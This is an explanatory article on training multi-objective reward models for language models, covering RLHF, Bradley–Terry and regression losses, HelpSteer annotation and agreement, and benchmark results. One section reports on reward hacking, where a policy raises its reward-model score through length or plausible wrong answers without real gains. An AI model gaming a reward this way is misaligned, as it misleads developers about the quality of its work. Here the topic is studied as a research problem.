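# Data scarcity and training objectives in multi-objective reward modelling for language models

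## What a multi-objective reward model is and how it is trained

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that estimates human judgement of the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among the answers a model produces. Most reward models return one overall score, but a multi-objective reward model returns a separate score for each quality its designers want to track, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. These qualities are called attributes.

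### Where the scores go

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare answers, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

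OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first training step and ranked four to nine answers per prompt for the second. The last step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers. People preferred the answers of the smallest resulting policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

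In practice the policy does not maximise the score alone. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Practice varies a good deal. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

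RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, it is still the dominant method for style and for preferences that are hard to write down.

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Developers use this when serving answers and to build better training data.

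### Backbone and head

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. They remove the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and replace it with a small linear layer. The remaining network is called the backbone, and the new layer is called the head.

The backbone processes the prompt and answer as one text and produces a vector of d numbers at every token (a word or a piece of one). It works from left to right, so only the last token's vector, h, can depend on the whole answer. The head multiplies h by learned weights. A single-score reward model has one weight vector w and returns w · h. A multi-objective reward model with K attributes has a K-by-d matrix W and returns the K numbers W h. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same 70-billion-parameter language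 model, and the architectures differed only in the head, which had either one output or five.

Extra scores therefore add almost no computation, but the human labels for them cost money. With d = 4,096, a head for five attributes has 20,480 weights, while the backbone has billions.

### Two kinds of label, two training losses

Reward models learn from pairwise preferences or from attribute ratings. A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. An attribute rating is a number that a person gives one answer on one attribute. In HelpSteer, a dataset widely used in this field, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity differs from the other attributes because, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out, its scale describes length, from succinct to verbose, and a higher rating does not mean a better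 answer.

In an invented example, an annotator compares two answers to the prompt "Why does bread dough need to rest after kneading?" Answer A is a paragraph on yeast, gas and how gluten relaxes. Answer B is "So the yeast can make it rise." The annotator prefers A.

The usual training loss for such a label comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each contestant a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and dividing through by p(A) turns this into

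P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Widening the gap to 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05. If the annotator had preferred B, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities predicted by reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons closely matched how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer.

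When trained on attribute ratings, the reward model predicts all five numbers for an answer. The regression loss is the squared distance between these predictions and the human ratings, so it can be computed without a second answer for comparison.

| Attribute | A: rating | A: predicted | A: squared error | B: rating | B: predicted | B: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
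| Correctness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Regression loss | | | 1.00 | | | 2.50 |

Reward models that output a single score are usually trained on preferences, and those that output multiple scores are usually trained on ratings, but this pairing isn't required. For example, Wang and colleagues also trained a single-score regression model on the helpfulness ratings alone.

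The literature uses the word "objective" for two things. In "multi-objective" it means an attribute, and *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses it this way for helpfulness and honesty. In "training objective" it means a quantity that training minimises, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. A model can therefore have five objectives in the first sense and only one in the second. The terms "attribute" and "training loss" are less ambiguous.

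### Relative scores and absolute scores

Adding 10 to both Bradley–Terry scores in the example gives A 11.2 and B 10.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the loss does not change. Pairwise preferences therefore do not determine the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, along with every ranking of answers to the same prompt. The regression loss does change, because its target ratings are on the same fixed scale for every prompt. Adding 1 to every prediction in the table raises the loss from 1.00 to 4.00 for A and from 2.50 to 7.50 for B.

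The difference doesn't affect best-of-n, since all n answers share a prompt. It matters when developers filter a large pool of answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. If a second prompt has answers scored 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the top two of the four answers retains one per prompt. Adding 2 to both of the second prompt's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but both of its answers are then kept and A is dropped.

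Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect on small reward models trained on HelpSteer ratings. They split the regression loss into a part that compares answers within a prompt and a part that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating, and trained models with and without the second part. Each model then selected the top 30 percent of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, including the averages raised the mean helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.118 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The model trained without them ordered answers to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3, so comparing the models only on within-prompt accuracy would have led to choosing the one that selected less helpful answers on average.

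### Why anyone wants several scores

One reason is that separate predictions make it easier to see what is wrong with an answer. The five predictions for answer B show that it is coherent and fairly accurate but has too little detail to be very helpful, which a reader couldn't tell from a single score of 0.4.

Another advantage is that users and developers can change the weights. Scoring the two answers by predicted helpfulness alone favours A, by 3.5 to 2.5. For someone who wants short replies, subtracting predicted verbosity gives 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B is chosen without any retraining. How useful this is depends on how often the attributes favour different answers. In HelpSteer, leaving out ties, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness did so in only 2.7 percent of pairs, so separate weights for them would change little. For helpfulness and concision, the figure was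 77.4 percent. Bai and colleagues found a similar tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, where reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. However, a single-score model trained on a mixture of both kinds of comparison performed well, so conflict between qualities does not by itself require separate scores.

The third reason is reward hacking, in which a policy's reward-model score rises without a real gain in quality. A reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, and optimisation tends to exploit the imperfections. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer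 version of the wrong answer. Best-of-3 over these answers would return the long, wrong one. Length is a common weak point. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers account for most of the reward gained in RLHF for helpfulness.

Optimising a policy harder against a reward model does more damage. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised policies against only one of the two. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracks the same process using a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold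 score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls. The relationship between the gold score and the score from the reward model being optimised was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that scoring several attributes makes reward hacking harder, because a policy has to do well on all of them at once and a trick that inflates one score will not raise the others. The argument is plausible but has limits. If the final reward is an average, a large gain on one attribute can still offset a loss on another. Scores that nearly always agree, as those for helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer, may also be wrong on the same responses.

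### How RewardBench scores a reward model

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced as the first general test of reward models. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as correct if the chosen answer gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50 percent. A multi-objective reward model must reduce its scores for each answer to a single number before it can be tested this way.

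| Category | Comparisons | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a clearly better reply in ordinary conversation |
| Chat Hard | 456 | trick questions and subtle differences, such as a polished reply to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | refusing dangerous requests, and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct against faulty code (984) and mathematics (447) |

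Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although they have different numbers of comparisons. The overall score is usually the plain mean of the four categories, so each comparison in a small category counts for more. One Chat comparison moves the total about as much as five or six code comparisons. The original leaderboard also included a fifth category of older test sets at half weight, but later users leave it out. Omitting it raises the score of ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model that led the early leaderboard, from 89.0 to 90.8.

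Two harder tests have followed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones in three styles, from terse to long and formatted. It reports results separately for the hard cases, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

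All these tests require only a ranking, which a model can learn from pairwise preferences. These are comparatively easy to collect, but attribute ratings are scarcer, and Zhang and colleagues say this shortage is why many multi-objective reward models score poorly. They also report that a training loss combining preferences and ratings enabled a 7-billion-parameter reward model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter one without additional ratings.

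## Why attribute ratings are scarce

Comparing two answers takes one judgement, while rating both on five attributes takes ten. Raters must also apply the scale consistently, so that a 3 for correctness means the same for an answer about eczema as for one about tax law. Zhang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in 2024, as one of the few datasets with high-quality human ratings on several attributes. It covers about 21,000 answers, while HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of pairwise preferences, has more than 160,000 comparisons.

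Ratings do have one advantage over comparisons when each prompt has many answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *HELPSTEER* that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of answers per prompt, while the number of possible comparisons grows roughly with its square. Four answers need four sets of ratings but allow six comparisons, and ten answers allow 45. This advantage disappears when each prompt has only two answers, as in HelpSteer2.

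### How NVIDIA made HelpSteer2

NVIDIA built the first HelpSteer dataset because a preference label does not record why the annotator preferred an answer, so a reward model trained on such labels may simply learn to favour longer answers. About 200 annotators in the United States rated four answers from one 43-billion-parameter model to each of 10,459 prompts. They first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 answers. After filtering, 37,120 answers remained, each rated by one person.

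A year later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed almost every step. More than 95 percent of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The team kept only the users' messages, to avoid licence restrictions on the replies. It removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because the annotators lacked the expertise to handle them. It then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts.

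Each prompt had two answers from different sources. NVIDIA's models wrote about 86 percent of the answers, the open model Mixtral about 8 percent, and people about 6 percent. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on the five attributes, looking at the two answers to a prompt one after the other. If the annotators' helpfulness ratings for an answer differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, and about 1,000 people took part.

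An example in the annotation guidelines shows how fine the distinctions are. A user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The same answer written as a full sentence also gets 4 for correctness and coherence, but 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, presumably because the user had asked for one word.

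In the final stage, filtering, Scale AI, the contractor that supplied the annotators, had at least two people review each annotation and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Only the three most similar sets of ratings were kept for each answer. The team then dropped a prompt if the helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10 percent of the samples. Over the whole project, Scale AI and NVIDIA discarded about half of all annotations.

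The final dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 answers, each with three sets of ratings, for a total of about 64,000 sets. If these are the half that was kept, the annotators produced roughly 128,000 sets, or 640,000 individual ratings at five per set. The same budget could have paid for many more simple comparisons.

### How closely the annotators agree

The HelpSteer2 team measured agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares the distance between two annotators' ratings with the distance that chance alone would produce:

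κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the mean squared difference between the two annotators' ratings of the same answers. D(chance) is the mean squared difference across all pairings of one annotator's ratings with the other's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1.

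Suppose one annotator rates four answers 4, 4, 2 and 0, and another rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They differ by one point on two answers, so D(observed) is 0.5. D(chance) is 4, so kappa is 0.875. If the first annotator instead gives 4, 4, 4 and 3 and the second gives 4, 4, 3 and 4, they again differ by one point on two answers. But the ratings are so similar overall that D(chance) is only 0.375, and kappa falls to −0.33.

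| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final dataset | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

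Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Some of the increase came from better instructions, which clarified, for example, whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Some also came from keeping only the three most similar ratings out of five and dropping prompts that people disagreed about, which raises kappa even if nobody has become a better judge. Two new annotators would therefore probably agree less than the final figures suggest.

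Coherence and complexity ended at a kappa of only about 0.43. Kappa is low when ratings bunch together, and most answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, with a mean coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4. The low value therefore doesn't have to mean that annotators were far apart. The effect on a reward model is similar either way, because small differences between answers are hard to separate from differences between annotators. Verbosity is also difficult to rate because the guidelines define it relative to what the user would expect, so two answers of the same length can deserve different ratings.

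### Better data against more data

To test whether this effort produced a better reward model, HelpSteer2 trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of four datasets and evaluated each version on RewardBench.

| Training data | Size | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 37,120 rated answers | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| HH-RLHF | over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
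| Open Assistant | over 160,000 messages | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 rated answers | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

Attribute ratings alone are not enough to train a good reward model. The smallest dataset gave the best reward model by almost 10 points. All four reward models did well on ordinary chat, and the differences came from the other categories. The first HelpSteer has the same five attributes as HelpSteer2 and more rated answers, but its reward model was only slightly better than guessing on safety and reasoning.

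It is less clear which improvement made the difference. HelpSteer2 has more annotators per answer, but it also has stronger and more varied answers, and its prompts come from real conversations, whereas the first HelpSteer consists largely of business tasks such as summarising a document. The comparison also used the training settings chosen for HelpSteer2, which may not have been the best for the other datasets.

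Research on pairwise preferences suggests that the choice of prompts and answers matters a great deal. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes from four preference datasets. On RewardBench, models trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher than models trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Adding more data from the same source often did not improve the benchmark score and sometimes lowered it.

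In experiments, random labelling errors did surprisingly little harm. Reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy after the chosen and rejected answers were swapped in 30 percent of the training pairs. If 90 percent of people prefer answer A and 30 percent of the labels are flipped at random, A still wins in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the labels, so the reward model becomes less confident but still learns to put A first.

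Random errors in attribute ratings should not change the prediction that minimises the regression loss if they average to zero, although the model needs more examples to find it. Errors that all point in one direction are worse. If annotators tend to rate long answers as more correct, more ratings of the same kind will only reinforce the mistake. So the high agreement in HelpSteer2 probably explains only part of its success.

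### Five ratings but fewer than five signals

The attributes also overlap, so their ratings provide less information than the same number of uncorrelated ratings would. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of variance they have in common, which is almost 90 percent. An answer's correctness rating therefore predicts its helpfulness rating quite accurately.

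The definitions of helpfulness and correctness inevitably overlap to some extent. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy, so an answer that leaves out something important loses points on both.

In the first HelpSteer dataset, coherence, complexity and verbosity add little to correctness as predictors of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that all four attributes together explained 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.8525, so correctness alone explains 72.7 percent, and the other three attributes add about 0.3 percentage points.

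An attribute that correlates weakly with helpfulness may still describe something else that developers care about. Verbosity is the clearest case. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.18 for complexity and 0.50 for coherence. According to Wang and colleagues, predicting verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish a long answer from a good one.

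Annotators agree least on these more independent attributes. In HelpSteer2, kappa is 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, which largely repeat each other, and between 0.43 and 0.55 for the other three. A developer who wants five reliable, distinct scores therefore gets roughly one, plus several less reliable ones.

### Ratings from language models

A language model can produce attribute ratings much faster than people can. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4 ratings of about 240,000 answers on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following. Prometheus, a similar dataset, has about 200,000 rated answers.

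A reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings will tend to copy its mistakes, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 scores only 86.0 percent on RewardBench. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Companies face a licensing problem as well, because OpenAI's terms of use, cited in the HelpSteer paper, forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". NVIDIA released all its HelpSteer datasets under a licence that permits commercial use.

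Zhang and colleagues provide a direct comparison of multi-objective reward models trained on the 20,000 human-rated answers in HelpSteer2 and on the 240,000 GPT-rated answers in UltraFeedback. They trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on each dataset, using ratings alone, as baselines for their combined training loss.

| Backbone | Ratings | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RM-Bench |
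|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | human, 20,000 | 55.8 | 84.1 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 42.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2B | GPT, 240,000 | 50.6 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | human, 20,000 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT, 240,000 | 76.3 | 95.5 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 57.2 |

With Gemma 2B, the human ratings give a score 5.2 points higher than the GPT ratings do, even though there are twelve times as many GPT ratings. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that GPT ratings are lower in quality. With Mistral 7B, however, the GPT ratings score higher by 10.3 points.

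The Mistral result deserves more weight because only Mistral learned enough from both datasets for the difference to mean much. The Gemma scores are close to chance, so that comparison is between a reward model that learned a little and one that learned almost nothing. A third backbone, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored 51.3 with human ratings and 50.0 with GPT ratings, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

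RewardBench may favour the GPT ratings slightly, because GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some of the Chat Hard questions. But Chat Hard accounts for little of Mistral's 10-point difference, most of which comes from Chat and Safety, and the GPT ratings also do better on RM-Bench. The most likely explanation is that a large number of imperfect ratings can be more useful than a small number of careful ones, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. Since the two datasets also have different prompts, answers and attributes, the experiment can't show how well GPT-4 would rate the answers in HelpSteer2.

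### When annotators really disagree

Careful filtering assumes that each answer has a right rating and that annotators who give a different one are mistaken. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, using MultiPref, a dataset of pairwise preferences, and the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators chose the better answer overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so MultiPref has preferences on separate attributes but no ratings.

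For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their helpfulness ratings for the two answers. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24 percent of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39 percent in MultiPref were divergent. In 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11 percent of MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better than the other.

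The unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations have a reported kappa of 0.389, far below the published 0.791. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the lower one may measure agreement on preferences derived from the ratings rather than on the ratings themselves. Still, the final HelpSteer2 ratings clearly show more consensus than the original annotators had.

Three of the researchers then read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

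| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% | 14% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

One MultiPref prompt is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift. The first answer has 356 words and the second has 53. Neither is wrong, but people want different amounts of detail. Errors that some annotators may have overlooked appear in at most a quarter of the cases, though the sample is small and the categories involve judgement.

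*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43 percent of HelpSteer2 answers, and that 24 percent of answers received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Correctness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 42 percent of answers, although correctness might seem the more factual attribute. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on overall quality in 46 percent of pairs, more than the earlier 39 percent because this figure includes slight preferences.

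Annotators disagree less about harmlessness. All of them agreed about it in 87 percent of MultiPref pairs, perhaps partly because many prompts raise no safety question.

A larger annotation budget can resolve only some of the disagreement between ratings. If ratings differ because of careless mistakes, more annotators will bring the average closer to the right value. But if half of users would rate an answer 4 and the other half 0, the regression loss is smallest at a prediction of 2, a rating that nobody gave, and more annotators would only bring the reward model's prediction closer to 2.

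Current training hides much of this disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter regression model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.22 points when they diverged. Training a policy with these scores would push it strongly towards one answer even where people are divided. Filtering out contested prompts makes the remaining ratings more consistent, but leaves the reward model with fewer examples of questions that divide people.

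### NVIDIA's move back to preferences

NVIDIA's next releases put less emphasis on attribute ratings. Later in 2024, NVIDIA added preference labels to HelpSteer2. In March 2025, it released HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 pairs of answers and no attribute ratings. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choices in one or two sentences.

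HelpSteer3-Preference used its annotators' effort to cover more kinds of task than HelpSteer2, which had excluded code and languages other than English. It has 8,857 pairs about code, 8,063 in 13 languages other than English, and 4,918 on science and mathematics. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and experience as software engineers to judge code. Adding five ratings per answer would have required much more work from people who were already harder to find.

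Agreement is high, with a kappa of 0.89, although the team again kept the three most similar judgements and removed pairs with large disagreements. The comparisons used a different scale, so this kappa doesn't show that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them.

The code portion also shows what a single preference leaves out. The instructions asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 65.5 percent on the code questions in RM-Bench and 54.8 percent on those in JudgeBench, another test of whether a model can recognise correct answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these scores are low because both benchmarks count only correctness. Separate ratings would have let a developer choose between correctness and style, but the two cannot be separated from a single preference label.

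Other preference collections from late 2024, such as Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, were mostly new combinations of existing datasets, including HelpSteer2. Researchers who need attribute ratings have also combined existing datasets. Wang and colleagues used 569,000 samples compiled for ArmoRM from several public sources for the multi-attribute version of their reward model, published in September 2026. The samples cover 19 attributes, but each has ratings for only some of them.

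## What ratings teach and what preferences teach

Experiments that compare attribute ratings with pairwise preferences usually change the data as well as the labels. If one reward model trains on HelpSteer ratings and another on HH-RLHF comparisons, any difference between them could come from the training loss, the prompts or the annotators. NVIDIA added preferences to HelpSteer2 so that the same answers had both kinds of label, and Wang and colleagues used these to compare the rating and preference losses directly.

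### The same answers labelled twice

After rating both answers to a prompt, annotators compared them on a scale from −3 to 3. The sign showed which answer they preferred and the number showed how strongly: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The scale had no zero, so annotators could not record a tie, although they could reject both answers as invalid.

As with the ratings, the team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs where these differed by more than 2 points, about 10 percent of the pairs. It then removed pairs whose average rounded to 0, another 22 percent. This left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training. If three judgements within 2 points of each other favour different answers, they must be a mix of −1 and 1, and their average rounds to 0. The three judgements kept for each remaining pair therefore all favour the same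 answer.

The preferences mostly agree with the ratings. Their correlation with the difference in helpfulness ratings is 0.90, and in 93 percent of strong preferences the two answers' helpfulness ratings differ by 3 or 4 points. But annotators also consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. About 27 percent of all pairs have equal ratings, so the preferences add an ordering to roughly 12 percent of the dataset. A five-point scale is too coarse to record a small difference, such as a clearer layout, between two answers that both deserve a 3.

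Ratings also contain information that preferences lack. A pair of answers rated 4 and 3 for helpfulness and a pair rated 1 and 0 can both get the label "slightly better", but only the ratings show that the first pair is good and the second is poor. There are also far more ratings, with five for each of 21,362 answers, or 106,810 in total, against 7,118 preferences. The comparison therefore uses the same prompts and answers for both, but different numbers of labels.

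### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley–Terry loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Wang and colleagues tested two variants that include the strength, m. The margin loss, which comes from Meta's Llama 2 project, subtracts m from the gap between the scores:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the plain loss by m:

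scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the bread dough example, the reward model scored A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and the plain loss was 0.37. If annotators consider A much better, m is 3, the margin loss is −log σ(0.8 − 3) = 2.31, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.37 = 1.11. If they consider A only slightly better, m is 1, the margin loss falls to 0.80, and the scaled loss falls to 0.37.

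The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair pushes its two scores apart during training. This table gives the loss and the size of its slope for a pair with a strength of 3.

| Score gap | Plain: loss | Plain: slope | Margin: loss | Margin: slope | Scaled: loss | Scaled: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (right order) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 (right order) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
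| −3.0 (wrong order) | 3.05 | 0.95 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 2.86 |

At a gap of 3, the reward model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently, but the slope of the margin loss is still half its maximum. Wang and colleagues suspect that this can disturb correct predictions. The scaled loss has little effect on such pairs and acts mainly on mistakes. When the model misorders a pair with a strong preference, the slope of the scaled loss is almost three times that of the margin loss.

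Scaling a strong pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times, because training minimises the sum of the losses over all pairs. One strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. This scaling probably also reduces the harm from labelling errors, because annotators make more errors when two answers are close, and close pairs get the least weight.

The weighting changes what the scores mean. Suppose the training data contains ten annotators' judgements of the same pair, nine that A is much better and one that B is slightly better. Under the plain loss, the score gap that minimises the loss is log 9, or 2.2, which corresponds to a 90 percent chance that a person prefers A. Under the scaled loss, the judgements for A have a total weight of 27 against 1 for B, so the gap rises to log 27, or 3.3. Because the scores now reflect how strongly people prefer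 A, they no longer predict how often people prefer it.

### Results with a 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
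| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
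| The same with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, nearly the same as the 92.7 scored by the best model trained only on preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the label, including the strength of a preference.

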